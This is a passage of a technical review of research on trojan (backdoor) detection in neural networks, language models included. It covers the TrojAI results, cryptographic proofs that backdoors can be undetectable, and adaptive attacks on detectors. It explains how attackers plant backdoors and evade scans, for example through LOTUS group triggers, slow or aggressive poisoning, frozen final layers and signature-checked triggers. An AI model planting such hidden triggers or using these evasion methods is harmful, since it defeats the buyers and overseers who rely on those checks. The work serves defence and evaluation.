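NIST withheld the test networks from teams while a round was running. Reese and colleagues explain that a team with its own copies could have spotted trojans by eye from the networks' inputs and outputs, whereas the programme's goal was software that works unattended. NIST also ran submissions on the public training networks, so a detector could have three scores: one on networks its builders had studied, one on the hidden test set and one on the holdout set.

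The three scores reveal over-fitting, where a detector has memorised its training networks and so does much worse on new networks from the same round. Finding over-specialisation, where a detector does well throughout its own round but badly on other rounds, requires running the detector on another round's networks.

Teams often over-fitted, but could see it happening and correct it. In Round 4, an image round of February 2021, three early detectors from the Purdue–Rutgers team did very well on the training networks and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next detector did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and passed the programme's target. Reese and colleagues found no case where test scores were much better than holdout scores, so teams had not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. A good TrojAI score therefore seems to hold for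 fresh networks from the same distribution.

Results differed on other rounds. The test team ran the detectors submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the networks from all three rounds. All the networks were image classifiers, since most detectors can't run on other kinds. This table summarises how well the stronger teams' detectors carried over. "Weak" means that a detector carried over a little.

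| Detectors | Round 2 networks | Round 3 networks | Round 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 2 | good | weak | poor |
| SRI, Round 2 | good | weak | weak |
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 3 | good (several) | good | poor |
| SRI, Round 3 | weak | good | weak |
| ARM–UCSD, Round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| Purdue–Rutgers, Round 4 | good | fair | good |
| SRI, Round 4 | poor | poor | good |

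Purdue–Rutgers' detectors worked on more rounds as time went on, which Reese and colleagues count as a success, but all the gains were on earlier rounds, whose training networks the team already had. For a buyer worried about new trojans, the relevant results are those on later rounds, and all of them are weak or poor. Purdue–Rutgers' Round 3 detectors worked well on two rounds but failed on the next one, two months later.

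The scores may exaggerate the failure, because the test team measured performance by cross-entropy and teams had adjusted their probabilities to suit each round. A detector that still ranked trojaned networks above clean ones, but with poorly calibrated probabilities, would score badly on cross-entropy even though its AUROC was high. Reese and colleagues don't report AUROCs for these runs.

### Three hundred networks out of 900 million

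Even within a round, the organisers can try very few of the possible trojans. For Round 4, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they could control, such as the number of triggers and the share of training images carrying them. They had around 300 networks to analyse, or 0.00003% of that total. Training a simple image classifier took them 5 to 10 hours on one A100 graphics card. At five hours each, training all 900 million would take one card about half a million years.

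Sampling a small fraction of the possible attack configurations can still estimate a detector's average performance precisely, because precision depends on the number of networks sampled and hardly at all on the fraction covered. But such a sample can easily miss rare weaknesses. If a detector fails on one configuration in a thousand, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of the configurations it fails on.

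The test team looked for weaknesses by training a decision tree to predict which networks each detector would classify correctly, then measuring how much each setting affected the prediction. In a language round of January 2022, the 25 best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.88, but they correctly classified only 32% of networks whose trojan used one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest. In an object-detection round of August 2022, accuracy was 94% on networks trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% on those trained for longer.

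Across rounds, a network's architecture and underlying dataset mostly didn't affect how well detectors performed, as long as both were well known. Training settings did affect performance, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, but the direction of the effect sometimes changed. Less accurate trojaned networks were harder to classify in the 2021 image round, while more accurate ones were harder in the 2022 image round. The test team hadn't controlled all these settings, so some of the patterns may have other causes. The team tried to run the older detectors on the newer image networks, which would have helped explain the change, but the detectors couldn't load the files after an update to the software library PyTorch.

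### Round 13 and the Fashion-MNIST test

The organisers deliberately changed the distribution in Round 13, in February 2023. The networks were object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports that the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers. The linear classifier, which separates clean from trojaned networks by their parameters, had an AUROC of 0.52, and the six variants its developers tried scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The same method had reached 0.96 in Round 10, an earlier object-detection round.

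The best entry in Round 13 was ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion detector from the Purdue group. It scored 0.93, only slightly below its 0.95 in Round 10. The better detectors from the next two teams averaged 0.76 and 0.72.

ODSCAN first picks a few pairs of classes that an attacker might have linked, such as cat and dog. For each pair, it places a patch on or near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch until the network labels them as the second. The search can change the patch's shape but must keep it a polygon. ODSCAN then checks how often the patch works and how confident the network is, because some patches can also fool clean networks.

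A second experiment with the linear classifier gave a very different result. Huster and colleagues divided their Fashion-MNIST networks by trigger, which was either a checkerboard that changes the image little in total or a watermark that changes no single pixel by much. They trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using separate clean networks each time.

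| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted weights | Sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The new trigger explains little of the poor results without sorting, since the unsorted method also did badly on these networks when the trigger stayed the same. With sorting, the classifier evidently learned something the two trojans share.

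A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why the classifier failed in Round 13. That round had 121 training networks across three architectures, while Round 15 had 120 across three, and the classifier reached 0.97 there. Sorting doesn't explain the failure either, because the corresponding sorted variant scored 0.53 in Round 13.

Most likely, the clean networks changed as well. In the Fashion-MNIST test, only the trigger differed: every network learned the same ten kinds of clothing, and the clean networks in both halves came from the same process. Round 13 used various datasets, and Huster and colleagues blame major changes in the distributions of both clean and trojaned networks.

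Weight analysis is especially sensitive to differences in what the networks were trained on, as an invented example shows. Suppose the classifier gives clean networks trained on street scenes a score of 0, and a trojan adds 1. If the test set also includes networks trained on pictures of circuit boards, and the different pictures alone add 2, then the clean circuit-board networks score 2 and the trojaned ones 3. With equal numbers of all four kinds of network, the AUROC falls from 100% to 75% because trojaned street networks score lower than clean circuit-board networks, even though the trojan still adds 1. ODSCAN depends much less on what other clean networks look like, because it tests whether a patch can take over the particular network being examined.

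Other differences could also have contributed. The Fashion-MNIST networks were small and trained from scratch, while the Round 13 networks were large and fine-tuned from public models. Changing only the triggers in Round 13, or only the clothing data in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

ODSCAN carried over to the new triggers because they still fitted its assumptions, so its success doesn't show that trigger inversion would carry over to every attack. Its search covers polygons and excludes triggers that alter the whole picture. ODSCAN's developers justify this by arguing that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily restyle an entire scene. That may be right for cameras in the street, but if the organisers had used a colour filter as the trigger, ODSCAN's search would not have covered it.

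### How hard the attacker trains

An attacker can freely change some of the settings that affected TrojAI's detectors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested such changes directly in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They point out that organisers choose training settings that plant trojans quickly and reliably. An attacker, who trains only once, can train slowly and accept a trojan that works less than perfectly.

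In one study, researchers planted trojans in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and recognising hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the models at three levels of intensity.

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
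| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | attack success rate of 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | attack success rate of 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | epoch 200 |

TrojAI's January 2022 language round used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data. So apart from training for 200 epochs, the attacker has to go only slightly outside the organisers' range.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on these networks. PICCOLO and DBS are trigger-inversion methods for text. The third was a meta-classifier that used the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights, a design taken from the winning solution in the Trojan Detection Challenge. They trained it on 100 networks with TrojAI's usual settings. On TrojAI's own sentiment classifiers, PICCOLO detected 81% of trojaned networks and the other two each detected 69%.

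Both conservative and aggressive training made trojans harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In the worst case, on hate speech, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Conservative training worked best against PICCOLO, and aggressive training against DBS and the meta-classifier.

Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. Trigger inversion searches for text that gives a low loss, meaning that the network confidently outputs the attacker's label. After conservative training, the network has barely learned the trojan, so the search may find the trigger and still reject it because the loss is too high. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. After aggressive training, the network responds to the exact trigger but to almost nothing near it,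 so the search has no slope to follow towards the trigger.

The meta-classifier's failure is more surprising, because aggressive training moves the weights further from those of a clean network, which should make the trojan easier to detect. But the meta-classifier had been trained on clean networks and moderately trained trojans, and the aggressively trained networks resembled neither. A detector that flagged anything unusual might have caught them, while also flagging clean networks trained for a long time. Yan and colleagues counted only how many trojaned networks each detector caught, so their results don't show whether a different threshold would have restored the ranking.

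They suggest adding networks trained at different intensities to the meta-classifier's examples. This would probably fix the failure they found, but it would also add another dimension to a space of which organisers already sample only a tiny fraction.

### Trojans that work only sometimes

Organisers usually reject trojans whose attack success rate is too low. But an attacker who can try the trigger many times may not need a high rate. With a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

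Reese and colleagues tested detectors on networks that had failed the entry requirement for two TrojAI rounds. In a question-answering round in August 2023, a trojan had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of how closely the network's answers match the attacker's. Most of the rejected trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors still did almost as well on them as on the official test set, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05, so the weak trojans apparently left nearly as much trace as the strong ones.

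The second test, on large language models from April 2024, had a different result. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set. On models whose trojans all worked less than 95% of the time, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Only 12 models met the conditions for this test, so the individual scores are rough, but a fall from perfect to near chance is too large for bad luck alone to explain.

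A trojan can also work reliably on some inputs and never on others. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only on one class. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) went further and divided a single class into hidden groups, each with its own trigger. Several of the researchers belonged to the Purdue group that took part in TrojAI, so they knew trigger inversion well.

The attacker first chooses the class to attack and sorts its images into, say, four groups. The groups can be based on visible features, such as hair colour or glasses in photographs of faces. They can also come from a clustering algorithm, in which case people usually can't see what the images in a group have in common. The attacker then trains a second network to assign new images to the groups, which determines the trigger to use on each image.

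Poisoning the training data alone teaches the network to react to any of the four triggers on any image, which makes the triggers easy to find by trigger inversion. Cheng and colleagues therefore also train the network to give the correct label when an image carries the wrong trigger, or the right trigger together with a wrong one. With four groups, each image has 14 such combinations, and the number roughly doubles with each extra group, so they devised a procedure that needs less computation than training on them all.

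Suppose a defender has 20 clean images of the attacked class, five from each group. Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern that changes the label of all 20. The attacker's first trigger changes only five, and stamping all four triggers on every image changes none. The defender could search on a few images at a time, but a pattern that relabels only a few images is also easier to find in a clean network. Cheng and colleagues report that LOTUS evaded or withstood 13 methods of detecting or removing trojans, in tests on four datasets and seven architectures. The attacker doesn't need access to the defender's detector and only has to know that many detectors look for a universal trigger.

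There is some theory behind the advantage of a narrow trojan. Reese and colleagues include an extension of the backdoor distance, Tang and colleagues' measure of how far a trojaned network's task differs from a clean one's. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of ordinary inputs on which the trojan works once the attacker adds the trigger. If triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in ordinary data, then

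$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(\mathcal{B})\;\le\; d(\mathcal{D}_P,\mathcal{D}_T)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\,\Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

As before, $\beta$ reflects how heavily the attacker weights triggered inputs, and $\kappa$ is how many times rarer they are than their originals in ordinary data. $\Delta$ measures how much the two tasks differ on triggered inputs, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, the distance is at most about 0.01 for a trojan that works on 10% of inputs and at most about 0.001 for one that works on 1%.

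In practice, the attacker can lower the distance by making the trojan more precise. A trigger that still works when slightly altered enlarges $\mathcal{B}$, and a trojan that changes the network's outputs on ordinary images has the same effect as increasing $\beta$.

### From images to language models

TrojAI ultimately concluded that detection techniques carry over poorly between domains. A technique that works on images often fails on text, and even when the general idea still worked, teams had to do a great deal of work to adapt it. The linear classifier is a partial exception, since Huster and colleagues applied the same procedure to images, text and game-playing agents with little change. But they fitted a new classifier to labelled networks in every round, so no fitted detector had to carry over from one round to another.

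Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call these models a security crisis and traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. TrojAI's own results on language models were more mixed. In the April 2024 round, the Purdue group's detector BAIT had a perfect AUROC, and when the organisers revised the round, it scored 1.0 again at the first attempt without any adjustment.

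BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an attacker has trained it to produce a fixed sentence, the first token of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries the tokens in the model's vocabulary as possible first tokens and looks for one that leads to the same continuation across many prompts. The organisers noticed a similar pattern in the triggers. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

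They then devised trojans without a fixed output. One made the model answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, written anew to suit each question. In the next detection round for language models, in October 2024, every detector scored below 0.6, close to chance, whereas the best score six months earlier had been perfect. The change of output is a plausible reason, since a method like BAIT no longer had a fixed sentence to recover, but Reese and colleagues didn't analyse the round because the detectors had done so badly.

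Reese and colleagues describe over-fitting to a round's particular features as a constant problem in the programme, which teams reduced by drawing on earlier rounds but never solved. Weight analysis became less effective as networks grew, and trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the later rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better on the test sets than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors miss different trojans. The benefit of combining detectors was less consistent on the holdout sets.

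## Whether a trojan can be undetectable in principle

When a detector misses a trojan, a better detector might still find it. To rule out this kind of improvement, cryptographers judge a cipher against every attack that a computer could finish in a reasonable time, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this standard to trojans.

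### What "undetectable" means

Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns a clean network $f$, while the attacker's procedure returns a trojaned network $\tilde f$ and a secret key for turning any ordinary input into a triggered one. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the seller can get any application approved by changing a few of the last digits of the amount requested.

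A detector $D$ examines a network and outputs 1 for "trojaned" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[D(f)=1]\big|$$

The trojan is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every fixed power of that size. If no threshold gives a detector an advantage above $\varepsilon$, its AUROC is at most $\tfrac12+\varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$, which is about 51% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

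The defender may know the attacker's whole method except for the key, and so could make labelled examples by running the method with other keys. Being given such examples therefore doesn't help if the attacker picks a fresh key for each network. If the trojan is undetectable, efficient detectors would score about 50% even in the new-detector game.

Goldwasser and colleagues define two versions of undetectability. One applies to black-box detectors, which have access only to a network's outputs, and the other applies to white-box detectors, which also have access to its weights and training data.

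### A trigger that nobody can forge

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. The trojaned classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives its usual answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

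The proof shows that anyone who found an input on which the trojaned and clean classifiers disagree would have forged a signature, by finding a valid one without the secret key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, and the classifier's outputs don't reveal whether it is trojaned. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

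This works for any classifier, and it defeats every efficient detector that relies on a network's outputs, including MNTD. It also defeats trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse uses the weights to guide its search, but even someone who reads the weights can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ. ABS might well flag a neuron that carries the result of the signature check, but it couldn't reconstruct a trigger to confirm that the network has a trojan.

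Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network's weights. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built the construction into image classifiers and found that checking signatures took a lot of extra computation, which might make a buyer suspicious.

### Hiding the trojan in random numbers

The white-box results apply to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training fits only the second set. The attacker uses the right data and follows the prescribed procedure exactly, but replaces the random weights with others that only look random. In the first construction, based on random Fourier features, these weights follow a regular pattern along one secret direction. Shifting an input by the secret key reverses the classifier's answer.

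The rest of training is the same for clean and trojaned networks, so a detector that could tell them apart could also tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. That problem is called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would give an efficient way to find approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

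The second construction uses ordinary units that output zero for negative inputs, and its security depends on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The detector has to decide which of two normal distributions produced the weights:

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top})$$

In the second distribution, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction $v$ that involves only a few coordinates. Someone who knows $v$ can measure the variance along it, but anyone else might have to search for it. If $v$ involves 28 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, there are about $2\times10^{51}$ sets of pixels to try. The conjecture is that no shortcut is fast enough when the extra variance is small. It follows from another conjecture, that no efficient method can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

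These two results rule out detection by any efficient method, including weight analysis. In the limit of large networks, a linear classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples would do no better than chance. The sparse PCA guarantee is somewhat weaker than the lattice one, because under it a detector's advantage over chance tends to zero but may not be negligible.

The theorems give no figure for a network of a particular size. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues ran the first construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). They found no detectable difference in weights or outputs, but didn't test the hardness assumption.

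The first construction may also hide a trojan well but give its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the trojan does.

### Extensions to deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for many deep networks. Even a detector that has unlimited computing power and analyzes the weights can't find their trojan. The trojan makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, so the attacker can't choose a label. The first layer must again be random and untrained, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

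If trojaned and clean networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, they must also behave in nearly the same way. They do here because clean networks of this type already contain such pairs of inputs. Nobody can find a pair efficiently, but the attacker arranges to know one in advance. The hiding isn't perfect. If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, a detector's best possible advantage is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, that is about 0.1.

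Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers trained in the usual way. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a sparse pattern in a network's last layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that telling the result apart from the original network with only noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training doesn't naturally produce such noisy networks. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the network with only noise added gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector has to pass it as clean.

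That is a fair requirement for a detector that must never flag a clean network. But the proof doesn't rule out flagging the added noise itself. If hardly anyone uploads clean networks with added noise, a library that did this could catch the trojans with few false alarms.

Their experiments also show how far real networks can be from the limit the theorem describes. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks had an average accuracy of 86.8% with noise alone and 78.3% with the trojan. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and if the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the reported spread implies that ranking these networks by accuracy alone would give an AUROC of about 97%. For a vision transformer, the accuracy gap was only 0.2 points. The three detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tried all used trigger inversion and did little better than chance. They didn't try weight analysis, although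 their theorem is about weights.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their trojan is undetectable but don't prove it. They explain that the 2022 argument needs weights from a known normal distribution and a secret direction chosen at random. Training gives weights an unknown distribution, and their secret direction comes from the boundary between two classes, so a detector could estimate that direction. They also assume that the defender can't train clean networks for comparison, which rules out most weight analysis. On CIFAR-10, their trigger made a trojaned ResNet-18 classify ships as trucks 93% of the time and a clean one 33% of the time. Planting the trojan made little difference in a vision transformer, where the trigger that turned cars into trucks worked 95% of the time with the trojan and 91% without it.

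In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues instead used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. They obtained white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks and language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest networks must then contain scrambled programs too, and that the method is far too slow for practical use.

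### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The 2022 results are the reason why Christiano and colleagues have the defender judge inputs as they arrive instead of scanning the network. Their game uses a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
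3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to tell which.

The order of the first two steps matters because it makes the attacker alter a function they chose before knowing the trigger. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 there and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 somewhere else. The defender would then almost always see an ordinary member of $\mathcal F$ outputting 0, and could only guess.

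For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal F$ can label in every possible way. If it is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the defender fails about one time in a thousand. If the attacker may change one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guess. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare changes.

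The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample of its inputs and outputs, then use the relearned function to predict the output on the suspicious input. The sample will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the relearned function should behave like the function before the attack. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

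Relearning may take far too long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever efficient learning is possible, and that defence is sometimes easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random and flips its answer on the trigger input. Even a defender who reads the whole program can't tell whether that answer has been flipped.

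This last result holds against every efficient run-time detector, even one that also analyses the weights. Like Kalavasis and colleagues' result, it applies only if the honest program is scrambled too. The game's trigger is one particular input drawn from $\mathcal D$, whereas the Challenge's patches worked on any image.

### Trojans made by ordinary training

None of the white-box proofs covers a trojan planted only by training on triggered examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what such training can hide. If an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can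 learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the first rule, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position of a list was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The second rule combined all the numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions were then only about 50% accurate on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

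The defender in this argument needs labelled triggered inputs, which someone scanning a downloaded network doesn't have. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from detecting that a network has a trojan. Kaneko's result removes one possible source of cryptographic protection but doesn't prove that a scan will succeed.

Zheng and colleagues study attackers who poison the training data, so their Trojaned Twin, whose outputs nearly match a clean network's, is closer to ordinary training. They report that their trojaned networks resisted the leading detectors of 2023. But having similar outputs is much weaker than being undetectable, because a detector may be able to add up many small differences. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any class of detector, and certainly not weight analysis, since it is only about outputs.

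Under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting trojans in classifiers is impossible for a customer who can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that it is impossible in general, which is too broad for a buyer who has the weights. Their white-box theorems don't explain why MNTD failed against the Challenge's best evasive trojans, which came from a different kind of training, and they don't imply that weight analysis will fail on trojans of that kind.

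The Final Round's perfect scores don't rule out undetectable trojans either, because a trojan planted through the random numbers could still evade every efficient detector. The value of the new-detector game depends on which networks a buyer will accept. If the buyer accepts random-feature networks and the lattice assumption holds, efficient detectors can't beat chance in the worst case. If the buyer accepts only deep networks with every layer trained in the usual way, nobody has proved whether detectors or attackers have the advantage.

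Some buyers can avoid undetectable trojans without having to detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer who pays only for computing power could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed procedure. That would block the white-box attacks in their paper, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished network or relies on the seller's expertise to design the training.

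## What an adaptive test by a detector's own authors shows

When no proof settles whether a trojan can evade a particular detector, someone has to test it by trying to evade the detector. The detector's own developers are often the first to try. Many detector papers now include an "adaptive attack" section, in which the developers act as an attacker who knows how the detector works.

The attack usually takes the same form. The developers identify the cue that their detector relies on, write it as a quantity $C(f)$ that they can compute during training, and add it to the loss of the trojaned network $f$:

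$$L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{trojan}}+\xi\,C(f)$$

The penalty strength $\xi$ controls how strongly training suppresses the cue. The developers train a batch of networks at each of a few strengths and report how many the detector still catches.

As $\xi$ grows, the trojan may stop working while the detector still catches it, which suggests that the cue is hard to separate from the trojan. If the detector instead starts to miss trojans that still work, the attack has succeeded. If neither changes much, the result is ambiguous, because the cue may be impossible to suppress or the attack may have been too weak.

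### AMDET

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented AMDET, a trojan detector for vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match pictures with descriptions. AMDET scans the text encoder, which turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. Image generators and other programs use these numbers, so a trojan in the encoder affects all of them. A trigger in the prompt might make the encoder produce the output for "cat" regardless of the rest of the prompt.

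A trigger that overrides the rest of the prompt leaves a trace. In a clean encoder, the tokens draw mostly on a marker at the start of the text. In a trojaned one they draw on the trigger, so their lists of numbers become alike. AMDET's developers call this assimilation and measure it as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_X=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

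This is 1 if all the lists point in the same direction. It was typically around 0.8 in triggered prompts, much higher than in ordinary ones.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so AMDET searches for a substitute. It inserts an extra list of numbers, $v$, into ordinary prompts and adjusts $v$ until the tokens become alike and the output moves far from its usual value. Unfortunately, a suitable $v$ also exists in some clean encoders, including the one in OpenAI's official CLIP. AMDET therefore flags an encoder only if $v$ meets three conditions:

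- The similarity exceeds 0.8 on at least 99% of test prompts.
- The outputs with and without $v$ have a negative cosine similarity on at least 95% of them.
- At least 80% of the curvature measurements around $v$ are positive, as they would be in a smooth bowl. Clean encoders tend to have a more irregular surface there.

In tests on 1,800 trojaned and 1,800 clean encoders, AMDET flagged an average of 88.89% of the trojaned ones (its recall). Of the encoders it flagged, 91.87% were trojaned (its precision).

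For the adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues used the average of $\mathrm{Sim}_X$ as the penalty $C(f)$ and trained 75 trojaned encoders at each strength. The last column compares the outputs that $v$ and the real trigger produce.

| Penalty strength $\xi$ | Attack success rate | Recall | Similarity to the real trigger's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.45% | 88.96% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 96.00% | 87.45% |
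| 1.0 | 97.5% | 97.14% | 87.26% |

The paper's text gives the last recall as 97.5%, but its table gives 97.14%. One encoder in 75 is 1.33 percentage points, so the three recalls differ by about one encoder. Two of the recalls don't correspond to a whole number out of 75, which suggests that some encoders weren't counted.

AMDET's developers conclude that it is robust against adaptive attacks, but the penalty hardly changed anything, and they don't report how it affected the cue, $\mathrm{Sim}_X$ on triggered prompts. If the cue fell from 0.8 to 0.3 and AMDET still caught the trojans, that would be impressive. If it stayed at 0.8, the attack failed to suppress the cue, as it was designed to do. The trojans still worked 97.5% of the time at the highest penalty strength, so the attacker could have used a much stronger penalty. The obvious next step was to raise $\xi$ until either the trojan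 or the detector failed.

The attack also addressed only one of the three conditions, although the detector flags an encoder only if it meets all three. The curvature condition looks like a better target, because when the developers relaxed its threshold from 80% to 60%, precision fell from 76% to 63%, a larger drop than relaxing either of the others caused. An attacker who had read the paper could try to train the surface around the trojan to be irregular, but these experiments don't show whether that would work.

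The last column gives some evidence in AMDET's favour. At every strength, the $v$ it found produced nearly the same output as the real trigger, so it was still finding the planted trojan and not a natural quirk of the encoder. But the adaptive results don't cover false alarms. In the tests the developers used to choose AMDET's settings, about a quarter of the encoders it flagged were clean, and high recall is easier to reach when a detector raises this many false alarms.

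### Attacks that lowered the score

Other developers have broken their own detectors. DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, is a weight analysis that reads only the final layer of an image classifier. It computes up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight, and compares the resulting profile with that of clean networks. A scan takes about a millisecond. The abstract reports that DFBScanner caught 97.17% of trojaned networks with 0.95% false alarms. (On a larger set of networks, false alarms rose to 4.19%.)

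Yu and colleagues tried two attacks that assume the attacker knows which part of the network DFBScanner inspects. One adds a penalty that keeps each class's final-layer weights and biases close to the average over all classes. In the other, the attacker trains a clean network, freezes its final layer, and plants the trojan by training the earlier layers.

| Attack | Caught on CIFAR-10 | Caught on GTSRB | Loss in attack success rate |
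|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the final layer | 65.0% | 56.7% | 2 to 3 points |
| Frozen final layer | 11.7% | 2.5% | 8 to 9 points |

DFBScanner also flagged 6.06% of clean networks on CIFAR-10, so against the frozen layer it did little better than flagging networks at random. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which a buyer might not notice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge can easily evade the detector, and suggest inspecting earlier layers as well. That might help, since an attacker can't freeze every layer and still plant a trojan by training. The 97% figure is in the abstract, but the 2.5% figure appears only at the end of the evaluation.

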